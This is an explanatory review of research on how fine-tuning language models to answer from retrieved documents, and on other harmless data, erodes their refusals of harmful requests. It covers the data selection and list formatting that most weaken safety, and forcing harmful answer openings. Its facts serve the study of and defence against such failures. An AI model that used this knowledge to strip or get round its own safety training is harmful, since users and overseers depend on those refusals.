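# Loss of refusal behavior when models are fine-tuned to answer from retrieved documents

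## What training a model to answer from documents changes

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using numerical weights learned in pretraining on very large collections of text. Companies that offer such models as chat assistants also train them to refuse requests that would be harmful to answer. Many organisations then adapt an assistant to a task of their own, commonly answering questions from documents such as a hospital's guidelines, a firm's contracts or a machine's manuals. They often do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, more specialised data set. Grounding tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to base its answers on documents placed in its prompt.

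Grounding tuning, which trains a model to answer from retrieved documents, changes the same weights that produce its refusals. Benign fine-tuning, on data that has no harmful content and isn't designed to weaken safety, can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Researchers disagree about what happens when the harmless data consist of questions about documents. Some think refusals weaken, as they do after other benign fine-tuning. Others think the task is too narrow to affect refusals. A third group attributes the loss to the documents in the prompt, which may reduce refusals without any training.

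### Retrieval-augmented generation

The usual way to give a model documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined a retriever, which finds passages relevant to a question, with a generator, which writes the answer. The retriever turned the question and each of 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia into vectors and picked the chunks whose vectors best matched the question's. The generator then read the question together with those chunks. They called the generator's weights its parametric memory and the index of passages its non-parametric memory, and trained the two components together to give correct answers a high probability. Many later systems skip the joint training and use software to paste a few retrieved passages into the prompt of an existing chat model.

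A model with documents in its prompt still draws on facts stored in its weights. Lewis and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, their system answered 11.8% correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. This helps when the weights hold the right fact, but it is a problem for a developer who wants every answer to come from the firm's own files.

### Why developers fine-tune for it

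Models sometimes answer from memory even when the passage they are given contradicts it. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) changed the facts in passages about well-known people and places, then asked questions about them. GPT-4o gave the passage's answer to 12.1% of the single-step questions and the remembered answer to 56.7%. The much smaller Llama 2 7B chat model followed the passage 61.5% of the time, and newer and larger models generally followed it less.

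That result may not hold for current models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed one false sentence before each of 450 trivia questions. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.1% of the time. When the model had first committed to its own answer, the figures fell to 84.0% and 85.1%. The two set-ups differ considerably, since Bi and colleagues placed the altered fact in an otherwise accurate description, while Jeripity Venkata used a bare assertion. The later work is also a preprint by a single researcher. Still, a model's tendency to keep its own answer over the document's looks like a weaker reason to fine-tune a strong model in 2026 than it did two years earlier.

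Retrievers also return passages that are related to the question but don't help answer it. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that the irrelevant passages a retriever ranks higher are more likely to mislead a model, so better ranking alone does not solve the problem. In *Parameters vs. Context* (2026), Huang, Sun and colleagues found that wrong or irrelevant passages can make a model perform worse than it does with the question alone, though some off-topic documents even help, according to the literature review in *MUDDLE* (2026). Joren and colleagues, cited in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), found that when the passages do not contain enough to answer, strong models often invent an answer instead of saying so.

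Training a model to answer from documents partly teaches it the form of a reply, which is to go straight to the answer in a fixed template. In *RAFT* (2024), Zhang, Patil and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B chat on questions that require combining two Wikipedia passages. The model scored 0.54 out of 100 without documents and 0.03 with them, then 35.28 after their training. They attribute the untuned model's low scores largely to an answering style that did not match the reference answers.

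### The kinds of training data

One harmless question from RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning) can represent all the common kinds of data. In what city is the head office of the Indian Oberoi family's hotel company? One passage links the family to The Oberoi Group, and another places the group's head office in Delhi.

| Kind of example | Passages in the prompt | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Document, question and answer | The two Oberoi passages | Delhi |
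| With distractors | The two Oberoi passages and one about a Ritz-Carlton hotel in Jakarta | Delhi |
| Unanswerable | Only the Jakarta passage | The documents do not say |
| Counterfactual | The two Oberoi passages, with "Oslo" in place of "Delhi" | Oslo |

Training on examples that each contain a document, a question and an answer teaches a model to answer from a document it is given. Adding distractors, passages that do not help with the question, teaches it to pick out the relevant text. RAFT uses one "golden" document, which holds the answer, and four distractors. Where the answer depends on two passages, as with the Oberoi question, both count as golden. The model is trained to produce a short chain of reasoning that quotes the golden text word for word before stating the answer. Sobhan and Haque (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware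 Retrieval Augmented Generation*, show how easily a developer can make such data. They cut technical manuals, textbooks and some novels into 1,040 chunks, had a language model write one question per chunk, and added two random chunks to each question as distractors.

In RAFT, Zhang and colleagues also removed the golden document from some of the training examples but kept the target answer, so that the model had to memorise it. The best share of examples with the golden document present varied from 40% to 100% across data sets. In the Oberoi case, the model would see only the Jakarta passage and learn to reply "Delhi". A developer who trains on unanswerable questions instead pairs the same prompt with an inability response, which states that the supplied documents do not contain the answer. An inability response may read like a refusal ("I cannot answer that"), but it concerns missing evidence,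 not harm.

Counterfactual contexts are passages altered to contradict what a model learned in pretraining, so that a developer can see whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's weights. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) generated 99,094 of them automatically in *Faithfulness-QA*. Their program finds the name, date or number in the passage that answers the question, draws a replacement of the same type from a bank of 76,953 entries, substitutes it throughout the passage and uses it as the new target answer. The altered passages can be odd, such as one with an actor born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and a model could learn to detect this.

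Some developers don't want the model to always follow the passage. Huang and colleagues label each training example by whether the passage, the model's memory or both support the correct answer. When the memory is right and the passage is wrong, they train the model to give the remembered fact, so the "Oslo" passage would be paired with the answer "Delhi". They also found that training on such conflicts caused some models to give empty or cut-off answers. In safety testing, a judge that looks only for harmful content would pass an empty reply to a dangerous request, even though the model had not refused.

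### What the training optimises

Most grounding tuning is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a given target answer. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, write the loss for the version with documents as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X, C)$$

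Here θ stands for the weights being trained, X for the question, C for the retrieved passages, and y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the target answer. At each position the model assigns a probability to the correct next token, given the question, the passages and the answer so far, and the loss is large when that probability is small. The question and the passages affect the predictions, but the sum includes terms only for the answer tokens, which in the Oberoi example are the tokens of the answer that ends in "Delhi".

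The training objective sums only over examples in the data set. Training moves the weights in whatever direction makes the target answers more likely, and no term in the objective preserves the model's behaviour on harmful requests.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. Bi and colleagues used DPO to train models to prefer answers from altered passages over remembered ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

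### Where refusal comes from

Developers train refusal with these same methods. After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it receives and has little tendency to refuse. Developers therefore pair harmful requests with refusals and fine-tune the model on the pairs. Later, during preference optimization or reinforcement learning, human raters or another model mark refusal as the better response to a harmful request and a helpful answer as the better response to a harmless one. The harmless requests are included to guard against over-refusal. Some companies also place separate filters around the model, but refusal itself is a learned tendency in the weights, and later training can change it like any other.

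Grounding data contain almost nothing that would maintain a model's tendency to refuse. Every target in Faithfulness-QA is a name, a date or a number, so none of its 99,094 examples can contain a refusal. Hwang and colleagues trained on 3,577 examination questions whose targets all explain why one option is correct. A developer who turns manuals into questions has no reason to write a harmful one. Nobody appears to have counted refusals across grounding data sets, so the general claim is an inference from how developers build them. During grounding tuning, a model therefore sees thousands of prompts for which the correct response is to answer or, at most, to report that the documents are insufficient.

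### Four cells

A tuned model that answers harmful requests in a document-reading product differs from the original chat model in both its weights and the documents in its prompt. Separating the effects of these two changes requires testing both models with and without documents. Hwang and colleagues measured accuracy in all four conditions, using an open model with 31 billion parameters and 697 questions from the United States licensing examination for nuclear reactor operators.

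| | No documents in the prompt | Documents in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | A: 51.94% | B: 62.27% |
| Tuned weights | C: 75.61% | D: 79.77% |

For safety, each cell gives the harmful-response rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get a response a judge labels as harmful. Many papers call it the attack success rate. The training effect is the change in that rate caused by fine-tuning, with the prompt set-up held fixed. It equals C − A without documents and D − B with them. The context effect is the change caused by adding documents or search, with the weights held fixed. It equals B − A for the original model and D − C for the tuned one.

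Each effect needs two values because its size depends on the other factor. Fine-tuning added 23.7 points of accuracy without documents and 17.5 with them, while documents added 10.3 points before fine-tuning and 4.2 after. Comparing only D with A gives a gain of 27.8 points but doesn't show how much came from fine-tuning and how much from documents. The context effect can even change sign. On a task of writing calls to software libraries, Zhang and colleagues found that documents raised the original model's score from 0.22 to 26.43, but lowered the score of a model fine-tuned on questions and answers without documents from 61.06 to 42.59. Harmful-response rates may not behave like accuracy, but they could show the same kind of interaction.

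Published experiments often leave a cell untested. The tuned model in the table above was trained on questions and worked explanations with no passages in the prompts, so it is not an example of grounding tuning. Hwang and colleagues did train a version with passages, following RAFT, and it scored 77.47% with documents, 2.3 points below the model trained without them. They did not test it without documents because RAFT presumes retrieval. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but a study of refusal also needs cell C, which would show whether the new weights are less safe even without documents in the prompt.

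The prompt wording also has to stay the same across a row. Systems that add documents usually add an instruction too, and Jeripity Venkata found that changing the instruction from "based only on the document" to "use your own knowledge" cut the rate at which models followed the passage from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. If a test adds passages and an instruction to answer from them in the same step, the context effect it reports includes the effect of the instruction.

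## The case that it weakens refusals as other harmless fine-tuning does

Most experiments on benign fine-tuning compare cells A and C. Researchers give a chat model harmful requests with no documents in the prompt, fine-tune it on harmless data, and then repeat the requests. The harmful-response rate usually rises. Grounding tuning may have the same effect, because grounding data also contain almost no refusals, and one of the data sets that raised the rate already includes questions about a supplied passage. These experiments used general instruction data, though, so the argument depends on how closely grounding data resemble them.

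### The first experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned the chat models Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They used two public collections of instructions paired with helpful responses. Alpaca has about 52,000 pairs generated by an earlier OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 written by Databricks employees. To imitate a developer who takes no safety precautions, they searched both for phrases typical of safety examples and removed 1,902 pairs from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly. They then trained each model for one pass through the data, using the officially recommended settings for Llama.

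The researchers wrote 330 harmful requests for the test, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5, and the harmful-response rate is the share that scored 5. The researchers used the same system prompt (the standing instruction placed before the user's message) before and after training, so the difference in the rate comes from the training.

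| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama gave the most harmful grade of answer to 40 of the 330 requests (12.1%), up from 2. Deliberate sabotage had a far larger effect, as fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of these answers to 80.0% for Llama and 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training settings also matter. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama's rate was 16.1% with the official recipe's recommended settings and 46.4% with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

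Dolly is the closest dataset in the study to grounding data. In three of its categories (closed question answering, information extraction and summarisation), the response draws on a supplied reference passage. Qi and colleagues trained on all the categories together and gave one rate for the whole dataset, so their results don't show whether the passage-based examples did more or less damage than the rest. Dolly's smaller increase doesn't show that passages protect refusals either, because one pass through Dolly gave Llama about 114 weight updates, compared with about 390 for Alpaca.

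### Which harmless examples do most damage

A training example can make a harmful answer more likely without resembling it in content. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, start from a standard approximation. Let z be a harmless training example and z′ a harmful request paired with a harmful answer. If one small training step on z moves the weights from θ to θ′, then

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta \, \langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta), \nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta) \rangle$$

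where ℓ is the loss and η the learning rate. The left side is how much the loss on the harmful answer falls. The right side is large when the two examples push the weights in similar directions, whatever their subjects.

They ranked Alpaca and Dolly examples by this kind of similarity and by a second measure, based on the model's internal representation of each example. Then they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the top 100 and tested it on 520 harmful requests. The original model answered none of them harmfully. The average rate of harmful answers over five runs was 13.0% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and 71.0% after training on the 100 that the second measure ranked highest. Training on 100 openly harmful examples produced a rate of 65.8%. For Dolly, the rate was 8.2% with random examples and 53.3% with the best selection. Training on all of Dolly gave 44.8% and training on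 all of Alpaca gave 34.6%, whereas Qi and colleagues found a higher rate for Alpaca.

Ranking examples by the direction of their updates worked only when He and colleagues also measured how far each update was from the one that refusals would cause. When they ranked by similarity to harmful answers alone, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did as much damage as the highest-ranked, 53.1% against 46.6%. An update's distance from refusal therefore seems to matter at least as much as its similarity to harmful answers.

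The most damaging examples were often lists, bullet points or arithmetic. When He and colleagues rewrote the responses in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The instructions had not changed, so the form of the answers must have caused the rise.

Including a passage in the prompt does not prevent a training example from weakening refusals. He and colleagues print four Dolly examples from the top of one ranking, and two of them include a reference passage. One asks for step-by-step instructions on making tea from a text about steeping times, and the other asks for details of a Florida lawyer's career from his biography. Both answers are numbered lists, so the examples may rank high because of the list format rather than the passage. A developer who turns equipment manuals into training questions would produce many numbered-list answers.

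### Newer models

The loss seen in Llama 2, a 2023 model, has also appeared in later models. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 random Alpaca examples raised its harmful-response rate from 9.5% to 26.25% on one benchmark. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, fine-tuned models on Dolly as one of several ways to get past their refusals. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives credit only for specific, usable help. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the mean scores were 0.300 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.204 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.224 for Qwen2.5-32B.

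A mean of 0.3 could come from full answers to about a third of the requests or partial answers to many more. The scores describe the models after training, so they don't show how much training changed them. Llama's score was probably low before training. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured a rate of 1.5% for the untuned model on requests from the same benchmark, though with a different judge.

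The main finding of Orgad and colleagues helps explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough to make a model answer harmful requests. They identified a very small set of weights that a model needs in order to write harmful answers, and setting those weights to zero left its ability to refuse intact. Damaging the weights behind refusal likewise left the ability to write harmful answers intact. Fine-tuning therefore only has to weaken refusal for a model to give harmful answers it could already write.

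### Forgetting

The oldest explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill while it learns a new one. Nothing in the training objective protects refusals, so they weaken as the weights adapt to the new data. Qi and colleagues proposed this in 2023, along with a second possibility, that training for helpfulness directly conflicts with training for harmlessness. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as forgetting and adapts methods from continual learning, the study of how to add new skills without losing old ones.

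Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that the updates that preserve safety lie in a small number of directions, while the updates for a task spread over many and often point against the safety ones. This implies that longer training should weaken safety more, and in their runs it did, even on a narrow task, school mathematics. But Qi and colleagues saw no steady rise. After one, three and five passes through Alpaca, Llama's harmfulness rate was 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0%. They suspect that a model trained for longer overfits and gets worse at writing harmful answers, which would hide a further loss of refusal.

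Forgetting through lack of rehearsal can't explain why a hundred random examples did four times as much damage when rewritten as lists, since both versions contain equally few refusals. Refusal also seems easier to restore than something the model has forgotten. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that benign fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests towards a refusal, and that this explains why safety is fragile and why developers can recover it.

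### The first few answer tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer a more specific explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, arguing that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens a model writes. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of their harmful requests. The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because a text that begins that way rarely continues with instructions.

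They then measured where the chat model and its base version differ. At each position k in a harmful answer y to a request x, they computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as they diverge. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' harmful-response rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

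Fine-tuning can therefore undo a refusal by changing the probabilities of a handful of tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the change at each token position. The first tokens changed most, and the rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. That experiment used harmful data, so applying the result to harmless data is an inference, though it has some support. Training that holds the first tokens close to their original probabilities makes refusals last longer under fine-tuning attacks. The list result also fits, since a reply that begins "1." has already passed the point at which the model would refuse.

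The account was still in use in October 2026, when *ShallowDefend* treated shallow alignment as a known property of current models and proposed training that makes a model assess a request before deciding how to respond. A model with that training would no longer depend on its opening words in the same way.

### Whether the original model would have refused

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, examine what each training example changes in the model. If the original model would already answer a prompt, training on a helpful response teaches it something about style or content but nothing about whether to answer. If the original model would refuse a harmless prompt, perhaps because the wording sounds dangerous, the same kind of response trains it to answer instead. The model may then learn to refuse less in general, which can carry over to harmful requests.

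To test this, they built four data sets from the same 100 harmless instructions and harmless answers, varying only how likely the wording was to draw a refusal from the original Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, the model's refusal rate ranged from 6% on the first set to 88% on the fourth. After training, the mean harm score on 520 harmful requests rose across the sets from 1.07 to 2.03 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.00 for the original wording. Each score comes from one training run, but the scores rose with the initial refusal rate at every step.

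The loss of refusals spread to harmful requests only when the model had to change its general readiness to refuse; a high initial refusal rate was not enough. If the model could fit the examples by adjusting to a superficial feature they shared, it mostly kept its refusals elsewhere. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples can pass toxicity filters, so a developer who screens training data for harmful content would not catch this problem.

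The same experiments weaken the broader claim about benign fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca examples, three newer models had mean scores between 1.00 and 1.13 on those 520 requests. The 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected gave means of only 1.04 to 1.59. A low mean can hide a few bad answers, since a model would score 1.13 if about 3% of its answers scored 5 and the rest scored 1. Even so, the effect is much smaller than in Llama 2 and hard to reconcile with the *DataShield* result for Qwen2.5. Differences in models, training settings and scoring could all contribute, and nobody has separated their effects.

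### What each mechanism predicts for grounding data

The three explanations agree on much of the existing evidence but imply different training effects for document questions. The table lists the effect expected under each, derived from its mechanism rather than from experiments.

| Explanation | Short answers to trivia | Harmless questions about sensitive documents | Unanswerable questions with inability responses |
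|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | A loss that grows with training | Much the same loss | Much the same loss |
| First answer tokens | Weaker refusal openings, but replies may be too short to do harm | Depends on how the answers open | Less loss, because "I cannot" stays in use |
| Would the original model have refused? | Almost no loss | A loss that grows with the share of prompts the original model refuses | No loss, possibly more refusals |

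Short answers are the hardest case to judge. In the Oberoi example the whole target is "Delhi", so all of the loss falls on the opening tokens, which determine whether the model refuses. In a 300-token answer those tokens make up about 1% of the target. Thousands of examples that begin with a bare name could make any other opening less likely, including "I cannot". But the original model would not have refused to say where a hotel company has its head office, so the training mostly replaces one kind of answer ("The head office is in Delhi") with another, and any effect on refusals would be a side effect.

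A model with this habit might also reply to a dangerous request with two or three words, which is neither a refusal nor much help, so the choice of measure matters. He and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on the most damaging Alpaca selection, 94.6% of replies contained no refusal phrase, while the judge gave 71.0% the top harm score. Grounding data with short targets could widen that gap considerably. Training on answers that quote the passage and reason from it, as in RAFT, would be more likely to raise both figures, because answers of that length can contain real instructions.

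Fine-tuning on sensitive documents is the best way to tell the explanations apart. A hospital's guideline gives the dose at which a painkiller becomes toxic, a court judgment describes how a fraud worked, and a security bulletin explains a flaw in a server. Questions about these texts are harmless when they come from a nurse, a lawyer or an administrator, but a cautious chat model may refuse some of them. Training it to answer those questions directly trains it out of the refusals. If Wang and colleagues are right, a model tuned on these documents could lose much more of its refusal behavior than one tuned on ten times as many Wikipedia questions. A developer can estimate the risk in advance by running the original model on the training prompts and counting how many it refuses. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 3.0% of a sample of 200 ordinary harmless instructions, but nobody appears to have published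 the rate for medical, legal or security grounding data.

A reply such as "I cannot answer this from the documents provided" begins like a safety refusal, so training on many such replies would keep that opening in the model's repertoire. But it would also teach the model to use the opening when evidence is missing. When a harmful request comes with a passage that contains the answer, no evidence is missing, and the rest of the model's training favours answering.

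The consistent format of grounding data could also limit the damage. Every prompt contains a block of documents, usually in the same layout and with the same instruction. The models that Wang and colleagues trained adjusted to superficial features of their prompts, and a model tuned on grounding data could similarly learn to answer whenever the block is present without becoming more willing to answer elsewhere. The training effect would then be small without documents (C − A) and larger with them (D − B). Nearly all studies of benign fine-tuning test only bare harmful requests. A developer who did the same would find the tuned model's refusals intact and could still release a document assistant that answers harmful questions.

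## The case that narrow question-answering tasks leave refusals intact

Some researchers think that training on questions about documents protects refusals because these questions usually have one right answer. General instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly contain requests for plans, explanations and advice, which have many acceptable replies. On this view, training on open-ended requests reinforces doing whatever the user asks, and the habit can carry over to harmful requests. Training a model to pick option B or answer "yes" is less likely to have this effect because those tasks look nothing like helping with a crime.

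In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) ran experiments to test whether a well-meaning developer who fine-tunes on data with known correct answers could accidentally produce a harmful model. They concluded that this is unlikely.

### Seven data sets with checkable answers

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven public data sets, one at a time. They made a single pass through each with a learning rate of 0.00002, using LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They used the prompt format recommended by the data set's creators or the model's developer, since an ordinary developer would probably use that.

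Each tuned model was tested on Harmful Instructions, a set of 520 direct commands, and Harmful Questions, a set of harmful requests phrased as questions. A classifier judged the responses and agreed with a human on 92.5% of a sample of 120. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful responses to 0% of the commands and 19% of the questions. After fine-tuning, the rate on the commands was still 0% for every training data set.

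| Training data | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmful Questions rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes/no | Yes/no questions | 0.89% | 32.91% | 17% |
| BoolQ, with explanation | Yes/no questions | 0.06% | 64.22% | 17% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 19.11% | 29.95% | 17% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a scene continues | 26.86% | 93.63% | 18% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 44.92% | 54.99% | 16% |
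| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 55.80% | 72.60% | 15% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical problems | 69.91% | 81.18% | 14% |
| WinoGrande | Choosing which name fits a blank | 50.91% | 52.01% | 15% |

The falls from 19% are small, and the model's answers vary from run to run, so the results are safer to read as no change than as improvement. Two other models gave similar results on PIQA. Llama-3-8B stayed at 0% on the commands, and GPT-3.5, tuned through OpenAI's service, went from 0% to 0.19%, or one request in 520. Deliberately altering the formats did raise the harmful-response rate, sharply for six of the data sets and less for BoolQ.

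Eiras and colleagues contrast these results with the increases that Qi and colleagues found after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different requests and judges. A fair test would involve fine-tuning on general instruction data with the same settings, then testing the model on the same harmful requests.

A model that learned little from its training would be expected to keep its refusals anyway, so the WinoGrande result is weak evidence that narrow tasks are safe. Each question offers two names, so a guess is right half the time, and training raised accuracy by only about one point. The HellaSwag result is much better evidence. Accuracy rose from about the level of guessing to 93.63%, and the model still refused about as often as before.

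### BoolQ and the missing passage

BoolQ is the data set closest to grounding tuning because it pairs each yes-or-no question with a Wikipedia passage that answers it. Training on it counts as grounding tuning only if the prompts include the passage.

Eiras and colleagues do not print their BoolQ prompt. They define a training example as "a task or question and the relevant context", which could include a passage, but the examples they show come from other data sets. BoolQ therefore can't count as a direct test of grounding tuning.

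The two versions of BoolQ offer a rough test of the effect of answer length. One trains the model to reply with only yes or no, and the other adds an explanation. Both produced the same two harmful-response rates, 0% and 17%. Training on thousands of one-word answers evidently did not teach the model to drop the opening words of its refusals, as the first-answer-tokens explanation suggests it might.

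The yes/no model is weak evidence, though, because its accuracy was only 32.91%, worse than random guessing. Eiras and colleagues extract answers with a program that looks for a fixed pattern, so many replies were probably in the wrong form. Even if that explains the low score, the model had not learned the task well. The version with explanations reached 64.22%, but BoolQ supplies passages without explanations, and the researchers do not say where theirs came from.

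### School mathematics, trained harder

Other groups have found a loss of refusals with one of the same data sets. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, but with a learning rate five times as high and six passes instead of one. They chose the settings that gave the best accuracy in mathematics.

Their results depend on which harmful requests they used. On the same 520 commands that Eiras and colleagues used, the harmful-response rate rose only from 0.19% to 0.26%. On DirectHarm4, a set of 400 requests that Lyu and colleagues compiled, it rose from 2.75% to 11.00%. A score near zero on the 520 commands therefore cannot rule out a loss of refusals. DirectHarm4 may exaggerate the loss, because its four categories are ones that fine-tuned models are especially likely to answer. The Harmful Questions result in the earlier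 study is stronger evidence than the 0% on commands, because the rate on Harmful Questions did increase greatly when the researchers changed the training format.

Some of Lyu and colleagues' results support the view that narrow data are safe. GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses on DirectHarm4 fell from 27.25% to 22.75% after training on GSM8K with a plain prompt. Llama's rate fell from 4.50% to 3.05% after training on ChatDoctor, a set of medical questions and answers. Training on OpenOrca, a broad instruction collection, raised Llama's rate from 2.75% to 36.25%.

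Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers found a loss of refusals with every narrow data set they tried. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to repair fine-tuned models and also reports how harmful the models were before repair. *SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) covers three telecommunications question-answering data sets. Both studies used a learning rate of 0.0001, as Lyu and colleagues did. The table gives the harmful-response rates on DirectHarm4.

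| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.0% | 11.3% | 18.2% | 14.2% |
| GSM8K | 27.8% | 28.3% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 12.5% | 23.5% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| TeleData (600,000 examples) | 36.7% | 27.0% | 34.5% | 29.7% |
| TeleQnA (8,000 examples) | 12.3% | 18.2% | 26.3% | 21.2% |
| TSpecLLM (80 examples) | 12.9% | 17.5% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

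All 20 tuned models were more harmful than the originals. Harmfulness also rose on the requests that Qi and colleagues wrote, though generally by less. For GSM8K and PubMedQA, a second classifier gave nearly the same rates as the first.

The figures are hard to compare with those of Lyu and colleagues. For Llama-2-7B trained on GSM8K, the two groups used the same learning rate, number of training passes and test requests, yet one found a rate of 11.0% and the other 27.8%. Lyu and colleagues counted only responses that GPT-4 gave the top harm score, whereas the other group counted every response that a safety classifier flagged. The prompt formats may also have differed. It is therefore more informative to look at how rates change within a study than to compare rates across studies.

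### Medical abstracts and telecom standards

PubMedQA may be the only dataset in that table that trains a model to answer from a supplied document. It pairs a question about a medical study with the study's abstract, and the answer is yes, no or maybe. The SafeMERGE paper does not state whether its training prompts included the abstracts. It measured accuracy with a public testing program whose standard PubMedQA prompt includes them, so training with them would have been natural.

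If the training examples included the abstracts, these are among the most relevant results so far, and they show a moderate loss. The rate on DirectHarm4 rose by between 6.0 and 12.2 points. PubMedQA did less damage than GSM8K to the two Llama models and about the same damage to the two Qwen models. Less training doesn't explain the smaller loss, because PubMedQA supplied roughly 200,000 examples and the models made more than four times as many weight updates on it as on GSM8K.

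The SafeCOMM study of telecom data is a related case. Its sample question asks which frequency bands a mobile standard defines, and the target answer gives the two ranges, with no document in the prompt. This is narrow question answering with checkable answers, and it still weakened refusals. The researchers wrote 125 harmful requests about telecom networks, and Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful responses to them rose from 2.3% to 28.0% after training on TeleData.

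Djuhera and colleagues attribute the telecom losses partly to lists, tables and formulas, the formats that He and colleagues linked to damage, but did not test this by rewriting the answers in plain prose. Surprisingly, training on the smallest data set raised Llama-2-7B's rate as much as the full training on TeleQnA did. The set had only 80 examples, a fifth of which the researchers held back for testing, so five passes came to about ten weight updates. The study does not report repeated runs.

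### Why the studies disagree

The learning rate is the best-supported explanation, because one study varied it directly. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on seven tasks, once at the rate that Eiras and colleagues used and once at ten times that rate. The higher rate reduced safety more in all three models on most tasks. It also gave higher accuracy on most tasks, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would tend to choose it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that well-meaning developers are likely to produce harmful models by accident, while Eiras and colleagues concluded the opposite.

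The number of passes over the training data seems to affect harmfulness less when the learning rate is low. Eiras and colleagues trained for longer on PIQA at a low rate, and accuracy improved while harmfulness stayed about the same. Lyu and colleagues used a higher rate and generally saw accuracy in mathematics and harmfulness rise together as training went on.

A low learning rate does not protect refusals from every kind of data, however. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used LoRA at the same low rate to fine-tune a small Llama and a Mistral on the general instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. This supports the claim that narrow tasks are safer than general instructions, but the support is limited because the models may have had few refusals to lose. The paper describes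 them as instruction-tuned but links to the versions without that training.

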